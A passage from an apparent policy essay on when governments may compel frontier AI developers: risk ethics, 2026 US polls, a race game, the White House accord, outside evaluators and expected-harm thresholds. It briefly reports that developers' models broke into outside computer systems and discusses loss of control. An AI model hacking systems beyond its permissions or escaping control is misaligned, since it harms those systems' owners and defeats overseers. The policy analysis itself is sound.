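| Russian roulette on a stranger | One death | No | No | Not if he dies | A criminal ban |
| Frontier AI | Disputed, up to human extinction | No | Many do, unevenly | Not for the largest harms | New, and different in each country |

The size of the harm can't explain these judgments by itself, because the roulette player threatens only one person and his conduct is the least defensible. Probability can't explain them either. Nozick (1974) points out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that mining or running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with enough chambers. Society allows the trains because they are valuable.

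Reactors and virus laboratories are the most useful comparisons for AI. The people exposed to them can't impose a similar risk in return, and nobody could fully compensate them for a disaster. Societies still permit both, but under much stricter rules than they apply to drivers. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school in England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory on the floor below. Within a few years, governments had moved the known stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, under international inspection. Governments let the research continue but no longer left it to each university's judgment.

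Frontier AI resembles the virus laboratory on most of these points, and the resemblance supports strict public rules more clearly than a ban. The analogy has the same weakness as the Istanbul rubbish tip analogy, because doctors understood smallpox far better than anyone understands loss of control over AI.

### Why paying the victims is not enough

A developer's promise to pay for any damage would not cover a global catastrophe, because no payment helps the dead and no company could afford to compensate the victims. Nozick made both points about harmful acts in general. He asked why the law forbids any of them, when it could allow them all provided the victims were compensated. Part of his answer is that money can't make up for some injuries and that the person responsible may not have enough of it.

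He also thought fear mattered. Someone who slips outside a house, breaks an arm and collects $2,000 in compensation might feel lucky. But if a man told her that he might break her arm next month and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month afraid. Other people who heard about such attacks would be afraid too, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for their fear.

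Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because people who know that secret attacks are allowed will worry about those too. That worry explains why a society would forbid secret games of Russian roulette, but it explains less well why a single game wrongs the stranger, who sleeps through it and is usually unhurt. A better explanation is that the player risks the stranger's life for amusement and gives him no chance to object or escape. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in testing and tells no one similarly denies the public a chance to object. Publishing the result restores that chance, but it doesn't mean people have agreed to the risk.

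Nozick also considered paying everyone who is exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. In ordinary life this would be very cumbersome, because millions of people impose small risks on one another. It would be simpler for frontier AI, because a government could tax the few companies that expose everyone and divide the money among the public. But the amount would be hard to set, because Nozick thought fairness might require paying victims what they would have accepted in advance, and many people would not accept any sum for a chance that their children will die.

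### A fair system of risk

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, a right that holds unless something outweighs it. He then looks for a rule to determine when something does.

Professional risk analysts most commonly use the rule that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson rejects this rule because it lets one person bear the danger while another takes the gain. For example, a polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole but harm the people living beside it. But requiring every risk to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would be too strict. Hansson gains nothing from a stranger's driving, so under that requirement he could demand that the stranger stop. Everyone else could make the same demand, and all traffic would end.

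People can escape this deadlock by trading risks. Each driver accepts some danger from the others in return for being allowed to drive. The risks can also differ in kind, as when one person lives beside a factory whose products she never uses but buys goods from a distant factory that endangers somebody else. Yet such trades could still leave nearly all of a society's dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

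Under this rule, a developer would have to justify the danger to a particular farmer in Kenya, as well as the danger in general. The developer, or the government that permits its work, would need to show that the farmer can expect to gain overall and will get a fair share of the benefits. Showing that AI will make the world richer would not be enough.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary and does not specify what share is fair. Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to determine which risks are compatible with people's rights have not gone beyond "philosophical sketches". The rule is therefore more useful for identifying who owes an explanation than for judging whether the explanation is good enough.

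### Replies on the developers' behalf

Developers can reply that every activity imposes some risk, so a rule requiring consent would forbid everything. This is a sound objection to a strict consent rule. Hansson agrees that such a rule would give everyone a veto over everyone else's driving and heating, and create "a society of stalemates". Requiring consent only above some probability of harm would help, but Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could set that threshold without being arbitrary. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to explain why imposing a small risk of death on them does not.

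The third premise still holds because it allows developers to impose risk without consent if they have a justification. People accept the ordinary risks of traffic because they benefit from the system and the rules apply to everyone, but they don't think the danger from sober drivers is a reason to leave drunk drivers alone. The reply that other activities are risky too does defeat a careless version of the argument, which holds that any risk from AI is enough to justify compelling developers.

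Another reply is that the people exposed to the risk may gain cures and wealth. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 US adults in May and found that 71% thought AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, though 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. If AI might produce cures, a patient with a fatal illness could reasonably accept a risk that the parents of a healthy baby would refuse.

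A likely benefit does not normally replace consent, however. A surgeon who is sure an operation will help must still ask the patient. A good expected outcome also does not settle whether a risk may be imposed. Hansson notes that minimising expected deaths works well for road safety, because there are so many accidents that the actual number of deaths comes close to the expected number. But a nuclear war would be too large for good results elsewhere to balance out, and so would human extinction.

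The strength of the appeal to benefits also depends on what the state would require. If developers could deliver the same cures two years later with much better safeguards, the benefits would justify building AI but not rushing it. A developer's lost profits count for less than such benefits. Nozick asks whether a factory's neighbors must compensate its owner for not being allowed to use an efficient but very risky process, and answers "Surely not." The appeal to benefits is therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban, or to any rule that would sacrifice most of the gains, but it has little force against precautions that would sacrifice only a small part of them.

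Developers can also say that people who misuse their models are to blame. This reply can't cover loss of control, in which there may be no misuser, but it does address the danger that more Americans worry about. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

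Two parties can share responsibility for a harm. If a thief steals a virus from an unlocked freezer, he is more to blame than the laboratory, but the laboratory should still have locked the freezer. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons. He opposed banning their sale, since most buyers have innocent uses for them, but he accepted warning labels and a register recording who bought what and why.

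The reply is right about many everyday cases. For example, nobody holds the maker of a word processor responsible for ransom notes written with it. But the reply fails when the developer can foresee a grave misuse, the model makes that misuse much easier, and a reasonable precaution is available. The state can then require the precaution without deciding who deserves more blame, just as it can quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong.

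### Whether the public can consent through politics

No developer could ask each of eight billion people for permission. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that cautious and adventurous people would choose different rules for handling risk, and nobody has shown that they would reach agreement.

A political decision is the nearest practical substitute for individual consent. When a parliament votes to let a company build a reactor, a resident who opposed it has not consented in the way a patient consents to surgery. But she could vote, read the safety case and campaign against the reactor, and the company must obey the conditions that parliament sets. The parliamentary vote gives the company a kind of authority that it would lack if it had started building without one.

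Frontier developers mostly started building without first seeking the public's agreement. Their defenders can answer that elected officials knew about the work and chose not to stop it. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The veto was a democratic decision, but it is weak evidence of public agreement because the state's elected legislature had just passed the bill.

Politics also leaves out many of the people at risk. Children and people not yet born can't vote, and a farmer in Kenya has no say in what Congress or California allows. American voters have a say, but many trust neither party to handle AI well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of US adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

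### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In the most widely reported poll, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, quote the outcome as AI that will "someday destroy humanity", which sets no date.

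Politico's poll also found that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. A pause had the support of 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of the wording. The first answer combined two opinions, that today's AI is sufficient and that further progress is dangerous, so someone who wanted both better AI and more caution had no obvious choice.

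In other polls, support for a halt ranged from under a third to nearly two-thirds, depending partly on the alternatives offered and on what would end the halt. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options in a national poll of adults published on 30 September. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A year earlier, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published that survey.

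The results agree better on direction. Labow reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted on 24–28 September. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour, with 9% against. Because the question included a possible slowdown, the result is more informative than one from a question asking only whether safety is good. But the poll didn't measure how much delay people would accept or specify who would set the standards.

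Many Americans also expect big benefits from AI, though concerns are rising quickly (YouGov, 2026). In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Under Hansson's rule, a system of risk should work to the advantage of the people exposed to it. Most of these voters doubted that this one did, though they could be mistaken about their own prospects.

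People may also hold an alarming opinion without acting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have been guessing, or seen nothing they could do about the risk. Ranking AI below other issues doesn't show that they accept the risk, just as ranking nuclear war below the cost of living doesn't show that a voter has agreed to a nuclear war.

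These polls make it hard for a developer to defend a claim of public support, and they give politicians evidence that a safety law would be popular. But a poll can't measure the danger itself, and answering one doesn't amount to giving or refusing consent. To consent, a person must understand a definite proposal and be able to turn it down, whereas survey respondents may know little about AI and decide nothing by replying. Even if nine in ten Americans told a pollster that they welcomed superintelligence, the remaining tenth and people in other countries would not have agreed to it.

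## Whether companies can restrain themselves without binding law

Most Americans in those polls wanted AI companies to slow down or meet safety standards. If companies did so voluntarily, a state could protect the public without forcing anyone, and legal compulsion would be hard to justify. Supporters of self-regulation consider this realistic because developers know their models better than any official and have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. Critics answer that a careful company loses ground to its competitors, whatever its managers want.

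### The race game

Game theory offers a simple way to state the critics' argument. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can choose care, which means finishing the safety tests and fixing the problems they reveal, or haste, which means releasing the model months earlier without doing either. The table shows the profit each would earn, in arbitrary units.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
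|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing, because rushing gets its model to customers first. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore earns 1 more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful. The table also leaves out the danger that two untested models pose to the public.

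A promise doesn't change these numbers. Even if A fully believes B's promise to be careful, A still earns more by hurrying.

A penalty can change the payoffs. Suppose the law imposes a penalty *f* on a hasty developer, and a regulator detects haste with probability *d*. The average penalty for haste is then *d* × *f*. Haste gains a developer 1, so care becomes the better choice only if *d* × *f* is greater than 1. If the regulator catches one hasty developer in four, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than a developer gets even in its best outcome. If the regulator catches half of them, a penalty above 2 is enough. Better inspection therefore allows a smaller fine, but inspection without a penalty has no effect in this game because the average penalty is still zero.

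If the penalty is large enough, both developers are careful and neither has to pay it. Each earns 3 instead of 2, so even two entirely selfish companies would be better off under the law.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly committed to safety but are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors. Felstead warns that this pressure could produce a "race to the bottom" whether or not anyone intends it.

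### Where real companies differ from the game

Damage to its reputation could make rushing cost a company more than the table suggests. If customers who learned of a careless release took away more than 1 unit of business, being careful would be more profitable even without a law. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said, "Safety is how trust is earned." But customers can only punish carelessness they find out about, and much of what worries safety researchers happens inside a company before release.

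Developers also meet the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other hurries, and then hurries in every later round. A developer that hurries first gains 1 in that round but earns 2 instead of 3 in each later one, so staying careful is better if it expects more than one further round on average. This reasoning fails if a developer can't see what its rival is doing or thinks the next model will decide the race. A company that believes superintelligence is close may treat the current round as the last, so repeated dealings offer the least protection when the stakes are highest.

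Accidents also hurt the companies that cause them. If rushing creates a one in ten chance of an accident that would cost the developer 15 units, its expected loss is 1.5 units, so rushing is unprofitable unless it gains the developer more than that. However, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer is worth 15 units, an accident that costs the world 15 units and one that costs the world 15,000 are equally bad for its shareholders. Self-interest therefore gives developers a decent reason to prevent ordinary accidents but much too weak a reason to prevent catastrophes. Managers and engineers also have other reasons to prevent catastrophes, including their own survival.

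The game's result depends on numbers that somebody chose, so it doesn't prove that self-restraint must fail. But it does suggest checking whether outsiders can detect carelessness under any voluntary scheme, and whether a company loses anything by being careless.

### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting the models' weights from theft. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement did not explain how companies would decide whether to release a model. The companies promised to release weights "only when intended", which left each company to decide for itself when to release them.

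*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies that had signed the commitments by then. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero on that measure. The study is therefore better evidence about openness than about safety, but outsiders still can't rely on a promise if they can't tell whether a company is keeping it.

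The next major round came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) asked each signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, held in France in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that agreed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and notes that speakers at the French summit talked more about AI's benefits than its dangers. A month after that deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI had produced only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

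Most signatories kept the promise to publish, some of them late, but several did not. Companies did worse on promises that required more money or time. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after announcing it.

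Other companies weakened their promises openly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI's safety framework has said since April 2025 that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Neither change broke the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to alter its approach if it publicly explains why.

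These two changes are the best evidence that the race game describes how developers really behave. In both cases, a company that had promised to be careful said it needed to keep its options open partly because its rivals might rush. A defender could reply that the companies were being honest, and that a careful developer that falls far behind will have no influence over how others build AI. That may be true, but every developer, including the leader, can make the same argument.

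### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The most prominent American experiment in self-regulation began after developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. With safety bills blocked in the Senate, President Trump invited AI industry leaders to the White House. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the executives signed voluntary safety standards, which Trump compared to a constitution, as calls grew for tighter limits on powerful AI.

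Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not parties to the accord.

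The text is about a page long and calls for four layers of checks. It set no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

| Layer | What it should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it hacking other systems | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
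| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them | First review meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

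These arrangements are sensible because a safety team that reports only to the executive in charge of launching products is easy to overrule, and it is harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears from an outside auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

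The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used AI for harm, but that threat is aimed at criminals who misuse a model and would do little to deter a developer from skipping its own tests.

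In the race game's terms, the accord could raise *d*, the chance that somebody detects carelessness, while leaving the legal penalty at zero. A careless developer would face consequences only from customers, investors, lawsuits or an angry president. Those consequences can be considerable, but the accord does not require a company to publish its auditor's findings in the form that customers and investors would need.

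It also matters who does the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for the profession, so that firms that do the work properly aren't undercut by those that don't. Both writers work for companies that sell audits, so they stand to gain from stricter rules, but their worry is reasonable. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, and if developers prefer lenient ones, auditors will compete on leniency. American accountancy had this problem until the energy company Enron collapsed and Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

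Those involved disagree about how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote as though the work were finished, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Evidence of restraint

In 2026, OpenAI gave up more than a purely competitive company would be expected to. After a series of security incidents involving its models, it paused training, and it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required either step. Each delayed a product in a market where a few months matter, and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would slow down too. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

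The timing weakens this evidence. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails, the executives had pressed for faster testing. A company that hurries, has an accident and then stops has shown that it can learn from harm it has already caused. That is valuable if the first accident is small, but it offers little reassurance about an accident that might be too severe to recover from.

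The leading developers have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

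An evaluator who works inside the company is better able to detect problems, because they can see how it trains a model and what its staff worry about. One who receives a finished model for a week can only test how it behaves. The right to publish matters even more, because the company could lose customers if a finding that would have stayed private becomes public.

A bank examiner works for the state. The bank can't ask her to leave, and her agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR can warn the public, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep giving it access or to act on its findings. The developers that most need watching are also the least likely to invite outside evaluators in. A legal right of access would solve that problem without dictating how developers build models, so it is one of the milder forms of compulsion.

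### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a more ambitious form of restraint, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as the science improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

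An agreement of this kind addresses the race directly, since a developer could be careful without falling behind if its rivals had to stop at the same line. To enforce the line, the companies need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, and a developer can calculate the score early and with little compute.

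Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers while barely changing how well it predicts text. A developer could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

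The exchange is encouraging in one way, because two fierce competitors discussed limits in public and one of them released data to help. But they are still far from an agreement. They have no accepted measure, no inspector and no consequence for a company that exceeds the limits, and the proposal would need the consent of developers who have shown less interest in slowing down.

### How competition law gets in the way

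Even developers willing to agree to hold back their best models may hesitate, because the agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and courts view the agreement with great suspicion. Two developers who agree to hold back their best models also restrict what customers can buy.

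Developers that agree to pause for safety reasons may still break competition law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it barred its members from competing on price because cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer's lawyer could distinguish a short pause after a failed safety test from a rule that protected engineers' fees, but might not want to risk the company on that distinction. Encouragement from the White House doesn't remove the danger, because private companies and state governments can also bring competition cases.

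Some kinds of cooperation are riskier than others. Felstead lists several kinds, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing safety methods, pooling computing power for safety research and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing scheme. Agreeing to pause is riskier than joint testing because it takes products off the market, but it would also do the most to stop a race.

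Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead favours such guidance, or legislation that creates safe harbours, which are categories of agreement defined in advance as acceptable.

A government could do this without compelling anyone, so it would be a natural first step for officials who believe in self-regulation. It would need care, because an agreement to slow down could also keep prices high and newcomers out, and the companies that wrote it would be tempted to call any convenient restriction a safety measure. Competition law may explain why developers haven't agreed to pause together, but it only partly excuses their record so far, since it has never stopped any of them from finishing its own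 tests.

### Why some developers ask for regulation

Companies usually resist new rules, but Amodei and Altman have asked for some. An innocent explanation comes from the race game, in which each developer earns more when all are careful than when all are hasty, but only an outside authority can guarantee that the others will be careful. A hockey player may likewise leave his helmet off for a slight edge and still vote for a rule that makes everyone wear one. Some executives also appear to be sincerely frightened of what they are building.

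Companies may also have less innocent reasons to ask for regulation. A large company may benefit from rules because they often have fixed costs, which weigh more on its smaller competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer that spends $1 billion pays an extra 1%, while a newcomer that spends $50 million pays an extra 20%. A company can also ask for a mild law to avoid a strict one.

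A blueprint that a frontier developer published in June 2026 could be read as support for binding rules or as an attempt to avoid stricter ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's three proposals. Congress would write recent and pending safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from making their own. A strengthened federal centre would evaluate frontier models, and the government would invest in defences against biological and computer attacks. Most people who want binding rules would welcome national standards and a capable evaluator. But the developer would then have to persuade only Congress, instead of fifty state legislatures, any of which might have asked for more.

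Companies can also gain influence through technical standards. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. This can happen without bad faith, because regulators who lack expertise ask developers for help and receive standards that the developers already meet. The accord continues this pattern, because its signatories will develop the industry's standards in their own meetings.

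A developer's proposal is better judged by what it would do than by the developer's motive, since a selfish motive doesn't make a proposal bad. The proposal deserves more trust if it would burden that developer, spare small companies that build nothing dangerous, and let an independent body decide whether anyone has complied. It deserves less trust if it would mainly cancel stricter laws.

### Whether to give self-regulation more time

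Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but holds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. There is a good case for this view. Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, while a statute might fix a threshold that soon goes out of date, like the one in SB 1047. Nobody yet knows which safety tests work best, and several developers may learn more by trying different methods than they would if an agency prescribed a single method to all of them.

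The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published a few weeks before the accord, grants much of this. It uses "soft law" for frameworks and codes that ask companies to behave well without legally requiring it, and credits them with speed, flexibility and a process in which companies help write the rules instead of fighting them. Its example is a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to submit unreleased models for government review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access, with no legal punishment for declining. The essay objects to treating such arrangements as permanent, which could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

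Other critics doubt that companies should be making these decisions. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, that developers need to make decisions that serve the public interest. Even an independent board committee owes its loyalty to the company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, as quoted by Duball, that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger, because the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

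Neither side wants the companies to abandon their audits, but they disagree about whether the audits will last without a law to back them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs support from binding enforcement or federal oversight, and the history of other dangerous industries supports that conclusion.

American chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For years the programme had no outside inspections and no real sanctions. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than similar companies that had not joined. Some companies seem to have joined to benefit from the programme's good reputation.

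After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute that sends experienced engineers to inspect one another's plants and reports the results to all the chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, found that it had greatly improved safety. But Rees also described its long failure at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers ignored its criticism for years. They changed course only after the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and used its legal power to order the plant to shut down in 1987.

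## How much evidence of danger justifies compulsion

When the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, it knew that operators were sleeping on duty, and engineers could explain why that was dangerous. Officials considering whether to compel an AI developer have weaker evidence. By the end of 2026, they had several real incidents, many tests and a wide range of expert estimates, but no AI catastrophe and no accepted way to calculate the chance of one. Whether that is enough depends on the standard of evidence they apply and what they want to make the developer do.

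### Proof, expected harm and precaution

The strictest standard is proof of harm, under which the state may compel a company only after someone shows that its product hurts people. This protects inventors from unfounded fears, and it works well for harms that are small, frequent and repairable. If a few toasters catch fire, an agency can recall the rest. It works badly for a harm that might happen only once and kill millions, because the catastrophe itself would be the proof. The speed of AI development makes this worse. UNRIC's *AI explained* reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have it.

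Under the expected-harm standard, the state multiplies the size of a possible harm by its probability. It may act if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds the cost of acting, even if the harm has never happened and probably never will.

American law has sometimes settled between these two standards. In a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, the Supreme Court's lead opinion held that a safety agency must show a "significant risk" before regulating, but need not prove it with scientific certainty. In the opinion's examples, a one in a billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would be too small to count, but a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing petrol fumes might well be significant.

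The precautionary principle requires the least evidence of danger before a government may act. In its usual form, which the International Court of Justice applied to climate change, it holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be grave or permanent. Some advocates go further and want companies to prove their products safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary rule forbids everything, including regulation, since every choice carries some risk.

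In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, under which people should avoid the worst outcome if (1) nobody can assign reliable probabilities, (2) the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and (3) they care fairly little about the gains they would give up. Loss of control over AI plausibly meets the first condition, but experts disagree about whether it is realistic, as the second requires. Whether the third is met depends on the restriction, because a patient waiting for a cure cares a great deal about what a permanent ban would take away and much less about a month's delay for extra testing.

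A government can require different amounts of evidence for different kinds of compulsion. An American police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly but probable cause to arrest them, and a prosecutor needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict them. The evidence required rises with what the person stands to lose. By the same reasoning, a state needs less evidence to make a developer report an accident than to close its data centres.

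### Calculating when compulsion pays

The expected-harm standard can be written as a short formula. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if the state does nothing, *H* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that a law would remove, and *C* the law's cost over the same period. The law prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *H*, so it pays for itself when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

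Suppose a law costs $200 billion and removes 10% of the risk of human extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $1 million each, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and a tenth of that is $800 trillion. The law would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction without it were above $200 billion divided by $800 trillion, which is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would lower the threshold by at least a factor of ten.

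The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. The table varies only the number of deaths and holds the cost, the effectiveness and the value of a life constant.

| Deaths | Loss at $1 million per life | The law pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $8,000 trillion | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |
| 800 million | $800 trillion | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| 80 million | $80 trillion | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
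| 1 million | $1 trillion | No probability is high enough |

In the last row, the law would not be justified even if catastrophe were certain, because cutting a $1 trillion loss by a tenth saves only $100 billion. People who agree about how likely a disaster is may therefore still disagree about a costly AI law because they disagree about whether the disaster could kill nearly everyone.

### What upsets the calculation

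The cost of a law includes the benefits it delays. Suppose the law in the example also holds back by a year medical research that would have saved a million lives in that time. At $1 million per life, the delay adds $1 trillion to the cost and raises the threshold from 0.025% to 0.15%.

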